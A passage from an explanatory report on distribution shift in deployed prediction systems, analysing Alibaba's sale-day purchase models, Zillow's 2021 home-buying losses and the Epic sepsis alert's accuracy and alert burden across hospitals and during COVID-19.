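The system first describes each day by a list of numbers, including purchase rates over the previous three days and the share of ads shown from categories that surge during sales, such as cosmetics and cleaning products. It adds the same shares for the first ten hours of the current day, then picks the two most similar past days. For 6 September, it chose 8 August and 14 June, both sale days, when purchase rates were 82% and 84% of the 6 September rate.

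The second step corrects for that difference in purchase rates. The current day's rate is still unknown, but the model's own predictions contain a clue to it. Suppose that in the earlier sale, 60% of clicks that led to a purchase had received a high score from the model, as had 10% of the other clicks. If 12.5% of this morning's clicks have high scores, the current purchase rate p must satisfy

0.125 = 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p)

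which gives p = 5%. If the earlier rate was 4%, each purchase in the old data should count 1.25 times in training, and each non-purchase very slightly less than once. The calculation needs no purchase labels from today, so late purchases do not affect it. It does assume label shift, meaning that buyers and non-buyers each score as they did in the earlier sale. It also assumes that the ratio between the two purchase rates in the first ten hours will hold for the rest of the day. In an example from Chan and colleagues, that ratio stayed between 0.85 and 0.89.

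In the third step, the system trains on the old data. The main model had already seen these examples, and models of this kind tend to overfit when they see the same data twice. The engineers therefore placed a small extra network on top and had the main model learn at a hundredth of its speed. The extra network turns an ordinary probability p into a sale-day probability p′:

p′ = p + v(1 − p) − up

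Here v is the chance that someone who would not normally buy will buy during the sale, and u is the chance that someone who would normally buy will not. If p is 2%, v is 3% and u is 10%, then p′ is 4.7%. The network estimates u and v separately for each combination of shopper and product.

The table shows the main results for 6 September.

| Model | AUROC | Predicted purchases as a share of actual |
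|---|---|---|
| Production model | 0.793 | 47% |
| Production model with a sale-day marker as an input | 0.801 | 48% |
| No correction for late purchases, latest two days left out | 0.826 | 54% |
| Production model retrained directly on the earlier sales | 0.779 | 72% |
| Full method without the purchase-rate correction | 0.874 | 80% |
| Full method | 0.875 | 99% |

Taobao's production model improved when it was trained without the two newest days of data, whereas Instacart had found it best to concentrate on the newest data. Taobao's latest labels were incomplete, and the usual correction relied on a pattern of label delays that the sale had disrupted. A marker for sale days hardly helped, possibly because months of continuous training had erased what the model learned from earlier sales.

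The purchase-rate correction barely changed AUROC but raised predicted purchases from 80% to 99% of the actual number, as expected under label shift. In the two earlier sales, predicted purchases were similarly low, at 82% and 84% of the actual number.

Alibaba then tested the method live during Double 11 in 2022. Compared with the production model, it raised revenue per thousand ads shown by 9%, the purchase rate by 16% and advertisers' return on their spending by 11%. These gains are very large for a mature system, probably as much because the old model did badly during sales as because the new method works well. But on 31 October, the new model still predicted only about 70% of purchases in the clothing and shoe categories that Chan and colleagues list. The system also needs ten hours of data, so the adjusted model is not ready until about 11 a.m. Chan and colleagues accept the delay because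 most purchases come later in the day.

The same method improved predictions much less at Fliggy, Alibaba's travel site. *COTTI* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested it on data from 11 November 2025. It raised AUROC from 0.790 to 0.800, and with it, predicted purchases came to 93% of the actual number. The predictions of Fliggy's ordinary model were already much closer to actual purchases than those of Taobao's, so there was less error to correct.

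Huang and colleagues proposed a successor that gives less weight to clicks during sales that are far from a person's usual interests, and raises predictions around the scheduled peak. In a ten-day live test against the 2023 method, the new model increased the purchase rate by 3.14% and revenue per thousand recommendations by 2.68%, but they give no margins of error. The test ended on 10 December, two days before the Double 12 sale, and the new model went live for everyone on 12 December, so there was no comparison group during the peak.

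The method may also underweight some of the new interests that shoppers show during a sale. Someone who normally books economy flights might buy a luxury hotel package at a discount, and the method would give that purchase little weight. Among purchases in categories new to the shopper, the share that the model ranked near the top fell by 0.08 percentage points. This drop is tiny and, without margins of error, could be due to chance.

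### When the sale ends

The opposite error should appear after a sale. Based on the figures for 28 May and 6 September, the purchase rate on the sale day was about 1.7 times the ordinary rate, so a model that had fully adjusted to the sale would predict about 70% too many purchases once prices went back up. The actual error is probably smaller, because these models learn from many days at once.

Huang and colleagues found that a model carried over from one promotion to another predicted 6.4% too many purchases, though both periods were sales. *Proactive Detection and Calibration of Seasonal Advertisements with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes an advertising system whose predictions fell well below the true rate around Thanksgiving and Black Friday. The system was slow to start showing seasonal ads and could keep showing them after the event.

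Both Alibaba methods limit this problem by keeping the sale adjustment separate from the main model. The 2023 system resets its extra network every day and searches again for similar days. Huang and colleagues add an increase that fades on either side of the scheduled peak. This increase can only raise a prediction, so it cannot help if the main model's prediction is already too high.

### Training on choices the model shaped

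Changing tastes are harder to track when the model influences what people choose. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes a cycle in which a system recommends products, records how people respond, trains on those responses and recommends again. If the model underrates a coat, few shoppers see it, so few buy it and the model gets little data to correct its estimate. Taobao's sports shoes may have had this problem during the sale, since low predictions would have kept them out of the places where they could have sold.

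*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) used a simulation based on real data from online retail and music streaming to measure how recommendations affect the variety of what people consume. The simulated users sometimes followed their own preferences and sometimes accepted a recommendation, and the recommender was periodically retrained on their choices. When users accepted recommendations at a constant rate, the variety of what each user consumed shrank over time, with every type of recommender and in both datasets.

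*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), an earlier retail simulation study, found instead that the loop broadened what individuals bought, while total demand generally became concentrated on fewer products. Both findings could be true if recommendations first introduce people to new products and repeated retraining then narrows the choice. The results might also differ because the simulations model shoppers differently, and neither simulation can show how large the effect is on a real site.

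A shop could break the loop by showing some products at random, but many of those recommendations would be useless to the shopper. The 2022 paper instead proposes changing how much each recorded response counts in training, to offset the influence of the recommendations that produced it.

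## Zillow's home-buying prices in 2021

Zillow is an American property website best known for the Zestimate, its automatic estimate of what a home is worth. In 2018 it began buying homes to renovate and resell, using algorithms to help set the prices it paid. It closed this business, Zillow Offers, in November 2021, after paying more for thousands of homes than it expected to get back. Zillow had to wait months to learn what a home would sell for, and it kept buying more in the meantime.

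### Today's value and a later price

Zillow paid homeowners cash for their homes, sparing them the long process of an ordinary sale. This is called iBuying, short for "instant buying". To set an offer, Zillow had to estimate the home's current value and how much its price would change before resale. Rich Barton, then the chief executive, said the business depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021).

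Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed with the US Supreme Court in a shareholder lawsuit, explains that the company preferred to buy many homes and make a little on each, because large profits would have sent sellers elsewhere for better offers. On a call with investors, Zillow (2021) said it had aimed to keep its average return within two percentage points of break-even.

An example with invented numbers shows how small the margin for error is. A company expects to resell a house for $400,000 in five months. Repairs will cost $12,000, and interest, taxes and selling costs will come to $20,000. The company wants to earn $8,000, or 2% of the resale price, so it offers $360,000.

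| Resale price compared with the forecast | Resale price | Result per home | Result for 10,000 such homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | $400,000 | $8,000 gain | $80 million gain |
| 2% lower | $392,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 5% lower | $380,000 | $12,000 loss | $120 million loss |
| 7% lower | $372,000 | $20,000 loss | $200 million loss |

Errors that affect single homes matter less than they appear to in the table, because they partly cancel out. If each of 10,000 forecasts is typically off by 5%, and the errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, the average error is typically about 0.05%. But an error in the forecast for the whole market shifts every home's forecast in the same direction, so buying more homes doesn't reduce the average error.

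### From expansion to closure

By early 2021, Zillow Offers had fallen behind its rivals, and in May the company said publicly that its pricing had to become more accurate. On 5 August it told investors that it had doubled its purchases in one quarter, and it credited much of the increase to better pricing models. This account comes from Hagens Berman's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), in which the shareholders' lawyers answer Zillow's petition. From July to September, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

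On 18 October, Zillow confirmed that it had paused new purchases and blamed a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later, analysts at KeyBanc Capital Markets reported that two-thirds of Zillow's homes were on sale for less than it had paid for them. The next day, Bloomberg reported that the company was offering about 7,000 homes to large investors for roughly $2.8 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021).

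Zillow (2021) announced the closure on 2 November. It lowered the value of its homes in its accounts by about $304 million, to what it now expected to recover. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Zillow held about 9,800 homes at the time and had 8,200 more under contract, according to RISMedia (2021). It cut about 2,000 of its 8,000 jobs, and by the end of 2022 it had no homes left, according to Zillow (2023).

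The homes sold faster and for more than the company had expected. Zillow (2022) reported that it sold 8,353 homes in the last quarter of 2021, compared with a forecast of about 5,000, and recorded write-downs of $93 million. It still lost an average of $24,738 before interest on each home sold that quarter, or about 6% of the price. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax over the year.

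Zillow based the November write-down on a forecast of resale prices that was too low. A few months earlier, it had overestimated the market when it bought the homes.

### A market that slowed

Zillow describes something close to distribution shift, although it doesn't use the term. According to its petition, an unprecedented rise in prices during the pandemic led the company to adjust its pricing upward so that its offers would not be too low. Price growth slowed sharply in the summer of 2021, and the same adjustments pushed offers above later resale prices. The housing economist Ali Wolf also blamed the pandemic for breaking forecasters' models, in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*.

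Other evidence from the time supports a slowdown but not a crash. Calculated Risk (2021), a blog on the economy, quotes Zillow's researchers, who found that price growth stayed at a record pace through August. In September, homes took slightly longer to sell and the number for sale rose slightly. *Zillow changes its 2022 real estate outlook* (Lambert, 2021) reports that two weeks after the closure, Zillow raised its forecast of national price growth over the next 12 months from 11.7% to 13.6%.

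A forecast can be too high even when prices are rising. If a model forecasts growth of 1.5% a month and prices rise by only 0.5% a month, a home held for five months gains about 2.5% instead of 7.7%. It then sells for about 5% less than forecast, which in the example above turns a gain of $8,000 into a loss of $12,000. This would be mainly concept shift, because the correct forecast for a house with the same features and recent price history is now lower.

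Some forecasters expected a much larger slowdown. Fortune (2021) compared Zillow's forecast of 11.7% with 2.2% over the coming 12 months from the data company CoreLogic and 5.3% for 2022 from the mortgage buyer Freddie Mac. If the model behind the offers predicted price growth as high as the public forecast, that could have contributed to the overpayment. However, the public forecast covered the whole country over a year, while the offers depended on prices in particular neighbourhoods over a few months.

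Zillow's rivals Redfin and Offerpad faced the same slowdown but said they would keep buying homes, according to RISMedia. This is weak evidence that homes could still be priced, because companies can plan to keep buying without making a profit, and the rivals may have bought different homes or had fewer unsold when growth slowed. A proper comparison would need the rivals' losses on homes bought in the same cities and months as Zillow's.

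### Sellers who accept the high offers

A buyer can overpay even when its estimates are right on average, because of what economists call adverse selection. Owners know about damp, noise and bad neighbours that an algorithm may miss, and they can compare an offer with what others would pay. They therefore tend to refuse offers that are too low and accept those that are too high.

Suppose a company offers to buy 1,000 homes, each worth $400,000, at the prices it estimates they are worth. Its estimates are $20,000 too low for half of them and $20,000 too high for the other half. If 10% of owners accept the low offers and 50% accept the high ones, the company buys 50 homes for $20,000 less than they are worth and 250 for $20,000 more. Its estimates have an average error of zero across the 1,000 homes, but it overpays by an average of $13,333, or 3.3%, on the 300 it buys.

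Adverse selection creates a distribution shift even in a steady market, because the homes a company buys differ from the homes in its test data. Covariate shift occurs if the model overvalues every house with a swimming pool and more owners of such houses accept the company's offers, because these houses then make up a larger share of purchases than of the test data. If the owners who accept are more likely to have a cracked foundation that the data don't record, the result is concept shift, in which the homes bought are worth less on average than homes with the same inputs in the test data. A test on ordinary past sales would not reveal this concept shift.

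The main evidence that adverse selection matters for home-buying companies comes from Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*. They studied data from 2013 to 2018 and built a model of the market that includes adverse selection. They found that the companies largely kept to homes that were easier to value and quicker to sell, as a buyer worried about hidden defects would. An article from Stanford GSB explains that these companies have to make quick offers to attract sellers who need cash, but also have to value each home accurately.

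The study ended before Zillow's expansion, so it can't show how much adverse selection cost the company in 2021. Adverse selection also doesn't explain the timing by itself, because owners could turn down low offers in the profitable months too. It may have worsened as the market slowed. An offer based on outdated price growth looks more generous as other buyers lower their bids, so more owners accept when the error is largest.

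Zillow's published estimates may also have made its models look more accurate than they were. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) describes a feedback loop in which buyers use algorithmic estimates to decide what to pay, and the algorithm is then trained on those sale prices. In the paper's theoretical model, the algorithm comes to overstate its own accuracy. A sale price close to the Zestimate is weaker evidence of accuracy if the Zestimate influenced the price.

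### Managers who raised the offers

Zillow's staff also changed the prices that its algorithm produced. Zillow's *Appendix* (2026) includes a district court's summary of the shareholders' complaint. The complaint describes Project Ketchup, a programme meant to help Zillow catch up with its rivals. Zillow had originally based its offers on both the algorithm's estimate and the judgement of pricing analysts. Under the programme, purchasing managers allegedly added as much as 7% to the algorithm's price, and purchases more than doubled in a quarter. On a $400,000 home, 7% is $28,000, or three and a half times the margin in the earlier example.

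Zillow and the shareholders suing it agree that the company adjusted its pricing upward, but they disagree about why. The shareholders' lawyers argue that managers overrode the model to buy more homes before anyone had fixed the model. Zillow's lawyers argue that the company was trying to keep up with rising prices. The two motives are hard to separate because Zillow would also buy fewer homes if its offers lagged behind the market. If Zillow's account is right, the adjustments began as a manual correction for one shift, the housing boom, and became a source of error when price growth slowed.

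The shareholders' lawyers point out that Barton put the pricing error at up to 7% in some cases, about the same as the largest addition. The additions may therefore have caused the error, but the largest was not necessarily typical, and a slowdown could have produced a similar error. The courts allowed the shareholders to sue as a group but did not rule on whether their allegations were true. In October 2026, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing, subject to a judge's approval (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*).

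The slowdown and the higher offers together probably caused most of the loss. The higher offers left little or no margin for a wrong forecast, and they led Zillow to buy thousands more homes shortly before price growth slowed. Adverse selection would have added to the loss in any market. An analyst would need the algorithm's original price, the managers' addition and the resale price for every home to measure how much each factor contributed.

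### Resale prices that came too late

The model behind Zillow's offers had to predict the price at which the company would later resell each home. From July to September 2021, Zillow bought more than three homes for each one it sold, so most of the homes it bought in those months did not yet have a resale price. Sales by other owners gave Zillow fresh data on current home values, but not on what its own homes would sell for months later.

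The delay can hide a slowdown even from a company that checks every sale. Suppose it buys 3,000 homes a month, holds each for five months and keeps forecasting price growth of 1.5% a month after the true rate drops to 0.5%. Homes sold one month after the slowdown bring in only about 1% less than forecast, because prices grew at the old rate for the first four months the company held them. After two months, the shortfall is about 2%, enough to remove the margin in the earlier example. The full shortfall of about 5% appears after five months, by which time the company has bought another 15,000 homes at prices based on the wrong forecast.

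On the November call, Zillow reported an average gain of 5.76% on homes sold from April to June and an expected loss of 5% to 7% for the last three months of the year. In the spring, Zillow was reselling homes it had bought earlier in a fast-rising market, so the business looked profitable while it was buying the homes that later lost money. Barton told investors that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible", according to Inman (2021).

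The renovation backlog lengthened the time between buying a home and reselling it. Zillow blamed shortages of labour and supplies, while the shareholders alleged in their complaint that contractors turned work down because the company had cut the size of renovation jobs and the rates it paid. Whatever the cause, the longer wait gave prices more time to move away from the forecast and postponed the sales that would have revealed the error.

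Zillow could not retrain on a few days of new outcomes, as Instacart had, because a home bought in September might not sell until winter. It could have tracked earlier but less direct signs, such as how long homes took to sell, and cut its offers or purchases when those signs changed. Even stopping new offers entirely would have taken time to work, because Zillow still had to complete the purchases it had already agreed to.

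A cap on unsold homes would have limited the loss from any one forecast, but Zillow had said that the business would be consistently profitable only at a large scale. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the company's conclusion that this scale would require too much shareholder capital, make its earnings too volatile and bring a much lower return than it had imagined.

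## The Epic sepsis alert in new hospitals and in the pandemic

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About a third of the patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early antibiotics and fluids can save lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so doctors often can't tell which patients with an infection will become dangerously ill. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of US patients, built the Epic Sepsis Model to warn doctors. In outside tests, the model was much worse at ranking patients by risk than Epic had reported, and in April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts because its nurses were getting too many. Distribution shift probably explains part of both problems, but the model also had a fault that would have caused trouble in any hospital.

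### How the model produces an alert

The first version, released in 2018, is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The inputs include vital signs, laboratory results and whether the patient has received antibiotics. The software rescores every hospital patient every 15 to 20 minutes and shows an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) gives Epic's suggested range as 5 to 8. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6.

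Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher who worked on several of the Michigan studies, describes the score as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. If so, a threshold of 6 means that staff get an alert at a 6% risk. His explanation appears in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

Epic fitted the model to records of 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015 at three health systems, none of them Michigan's (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

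Sepsis has several definitions, which differ on who has it and when it begins. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh objects to both choices. Billing habits differ between hospitals and departments, and clinicians miss some cases of sepsis. The model therefore learned to predict when a clinician would recognise sepsis, which can differ from when a patient develops it.

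### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The table sorts the stays by whether the score reached 6 in time to count as a prediction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
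| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all stays. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 5% of the others. An alert roughly doubled the odds of sepsis from what they were before the alert, whereas the invented hospital alarm in the first section multiplied them by eight. The AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, and calibration was poor.

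Staff who checked each patient only at the first alert would have had to check eight patients to find one case of sepsis. If they had instead checked at every high score to find sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients for each case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

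Many of the cases the model caught were already under treatment. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports only 183 flagged patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

### Why Epic's own figure was higher

The Michigan researchers changed the test as well as the hospital, so the fall from around 0.8 to 0.63 may not be due to the new hospital alone. They used a clinical definition of sepsis, close to the one US health agencies use, and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms.

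Results can depend heavily on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the model's second version on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system around Boston. With the same patients and the same scores, the AUROC was 0.85 under one standard definition, 0.89 under another and 0.94 under a third. The share of visits with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, depending on the definition. A researcher who compared two hospitals without checking their definitions could easily mistake such a difference in sepsis rates for label shift.

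The model's performance also depends on the hospital. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran the first version at four US health systems with the same sepsis definition and method, and its AUROC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. An earlier study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems, which would make this a covariate shift towards harder cases.

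Pooled evidence supports Michigan's result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model's first version, covering more than 900,000 patients in total, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Whatever mixture of causes explains the shortfall, a hospital that installed the model in those years had no good reason to expect an AUROC of 0.8.

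### Fewer patients, more alerts

In March 2020, American hospitals cancelled planned operations to free beds for COVID-19 patients. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) tracked sepsis alerts at hospitals in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case, applied Michigan's threshold of 6 everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

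| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before and three weeks after, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%.

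The cancelled operations can account for the early part of this increase. Patients who come in for planned surgery are mostly less ill than others, so keeping them at home empties many beds but prevents few alerts. If the 3,525 patients missing from the daily count had never set off any alerts, the original 953 alerts would have been spread over the remaining 6,634 patients, a share of 14%, which is close to the hospitals' actual share after two weeks.

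But cancellations cannot raise the number of alerts, which rose from 1,042 a day in the second week to 1,504 in the fifth while the number of patients barely changed. The newer patients must have had higher scores than those they replaced, presumably because many of them had COVID-19.

Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, when the numbers were climbing fastest, because nurses complained that the volume of alerts had become untenable. The alerts also weighed on the nurses emotionally. According to MedCity News (2021), they wondered at each warning whether they were failing the patient.

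Staff who have answered many false alarms can start to respond more slowly to real ones, or not at all, a problem hospitals call alert fatigue. The worry is reasonable here, but Wong and colleagues did not measure it. They also point out that even correct alerts can be a burden when staff are short. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so nurses already had plenty of urgent work.

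Judging by the earlier Michigan data, the alert would have flagged about four patients a week during the pause who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in good time. Dutta and colleagues cite an association between each hour's delay and a 4% rise in deaths, so the loss was not trivial. But the alert would also have flagged about 150 other stays a week when staff had no attention to spare, so pausing it looks defensible. Michigan did turn the alerts back on at some point, since it was still using them when it switched to the second version in November 2024.

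### Sicker patients or worse predictions

The 24-hospital study counted alerts but didn't measure how many were wrong, so it can't show whether the share of correct alerts changed. Even a perfect model would have produced more alerts in April 2020 if more of the patients were about to develop sepsis. The study does show that the case mix changed, so at least the model's inputs had shifted.

Concept shift is plausible too. COVID-19 alone can cause fever and fast breathing, so a high score based on those signs might not have meant what it did in 2015. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals built their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections. Antibiotics do nothing against a virus, so even a correct alert could have prompted the wrong treatment.

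The nine-hospital study offers the best evidence on accuracy. Kamran and colleagues cite its finding that the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, even though the number of alerts differed greatly between the two groups. This counts against the idea that the model broke down for COVID-19 patients, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a model can rank patients well and still score them too high. If it gave every COVID-19 patient three extra points, many more of them would cross the alert threshold of 6 without having sepsis.

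The missing figure is the share of alerts that were correct at a threshold of 6, before and after the first COVID-19 cases. Without it, the safest interpretation is that the mix of patients really did change a lot and that errors also increased by an unknown amount.

### A score that followed the doctors

An alert is useful only if it comes before the clinician has worked out what is wrong, so Kamran and colleagues measured how well the model performed up to that moment. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They inferred that a clinician suspected sepsis from orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate measurement (a blood test that can reveal failing circulation).

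| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign of clinical suspicion as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, an alert is correct 5% of the time, and about 5% of all patients developed sepsis, so the alert gave the staff almost no useful information. In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of those orders came before the patient met the criteria. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis in the earlier tests came from detecting that a doctor had already acted. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) quotes Jenna Wiens, who led the work and suspects that the records unintentionally encode clinicians' suspicions. It also gives the AUROC as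 53%, which is the result for scores before a blood culture alone.

The AUROC below 0.5 may be an artefact of how Kamran and colleagues scored each stay, rather than a sign that the model was worse than guessing. They gave each stay its highest score up to the cut-off. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, whereas the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours and so had far more chances to get a stray high score.

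Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 also occurred because less information is available early in a stay. To gauge this effect, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. This suggests that roughly 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 fall came from predicting earlier, and the remaining 0.06 from its reliance on what clinicians had done. The second share could be larger, because nurses' assessments may partly reflect their own suspicion of sepsis.

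Researchers call this problem label leakage, because information about the outcome has leaked into the inputs. It is a design fault rather than a distribution shift, because it doesn't depend on any difference between the old data and the new. Antibiotics were associated with sepsis both in Epic's three health systems and in Michigan. If Epic had run the same test on its own training data, with the late scores removed, it would very likely have seen a similar drop. Retraining on Michigan's records would not have helped if the inputs and the definition of onset had stayed the same.

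The fault may still have made the model more vulnerable to shift. The body responds to infection in much the same way everywhere, but how readily doctors order tests or start antibiotics as a precaution varies between hospitals and could have changed suddenly in March 2020. If doctors began giving COVID-19 patients precautionary antibiotics, that alone would have raised scores. None of the studies separates this effect from that of sicker patients.

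### Epic's replies

In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic disputes the 2021 study, arguing that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would have suited doctors and nurses better. This criticism is partly valid for the number of false alarms, but the study's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a different threshold would not have changed the AUROC. EHRIntelligence also describes a 2023 study in which higher thresholds reduced false alarms but missed too many cases and detected the others later.

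Epic's stronger argument is that patients did better where hospitals used the model. In 2021 the company cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. After the 2024 paper, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that published studies had found that patients had 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in overall antibiotic use.

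A model that ranks patients so poorly might still save lives if its alert makes a team look again at a patient it would otherwise have left until later. The antibiotic figure probably comes from a 2022 randomised trial, cited by Kamran and colleagues, in which an emergency department sent the warnings to pharmacists as well as doctors. A result like that comes from the alert, pharmacists and doctors together, so another hospital that installs only the software may not get it. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

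Mortality figures are harder to trust unless they come from a randomised comparison. If alerts lead doctors to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis falls even if every patient fares the same as before. Hospitals that install an alert also often train their staff at the same time, and the training could itself reduce deaths.

### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. The model combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis based on signs of infection together with failing organs. Hospitals can now train the model on their own past patients.

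The largest outside test covers 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. All four had tuned the model locally. For the test, Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold needed | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
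| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one on the same patients at every site. It also performed much better before clinicians had shown any suspicion of sepsis, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found no loss of performance when they kept only scores from before an antibiotic or blood culture order, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. The new version seems to rely much less on clinicians' existing suspicion, though it may still rely on it to some extent.

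The rise in AUROC from 0.63 in 2021 to these figures overstates the progress. The newer studies include people who visited the emergency department and went home, most of whom were unlikely to have sepsis and are easy to rank as low risk. In the Mass General Brigham data, the AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. The old version's AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits is the fairer baseline.

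Local training did not make the model's scores comparable between hospitals. A threshold of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to one of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. The model is also unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, so the test excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

These results may involve a feedback loop. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that persuades a doctor to order both can help make itself count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that the rate of sepsis stayed level after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff. They trained the model on visits from early 2023, tested it from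 March to August 2024 and saw no drift within those months, although less than half a year is a short time to look for it.

Whether local training helps is still uncertain, because none of these studies compared the tuned and untuned models on the same patients. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the tuned versions.

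But that figure uses one score per stay. When Tuttle and colleagues tested how well each hourly score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUROC was only 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Tuned models did better on similar tests, with an AUROC of 0.84 at Mass General Brigham. Local training may explain the difference, but Tuttle and colleagues also used a harder test, because they compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay.

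The alert burden that led Michigan to pause the first version remains with the new model. Staff at the four health systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. To reduce this burden, Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, correct ones.

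Many hospitals have not yet switched to the second version. In August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using the first version and 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, using the second.

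## Medical image readers moved to new hospitals and clinics

Some medical models estimate whether an image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of the eye, shows disease. Like the Epic sepsis model, which uses patient records, they can do worse at a new site because the patients are different. The images may differ too, since cameras, lighting and staff habits vary between clinics. Google ran into this problem when it brought a system for detecting diabetic eye disease to clinics in Thailand.

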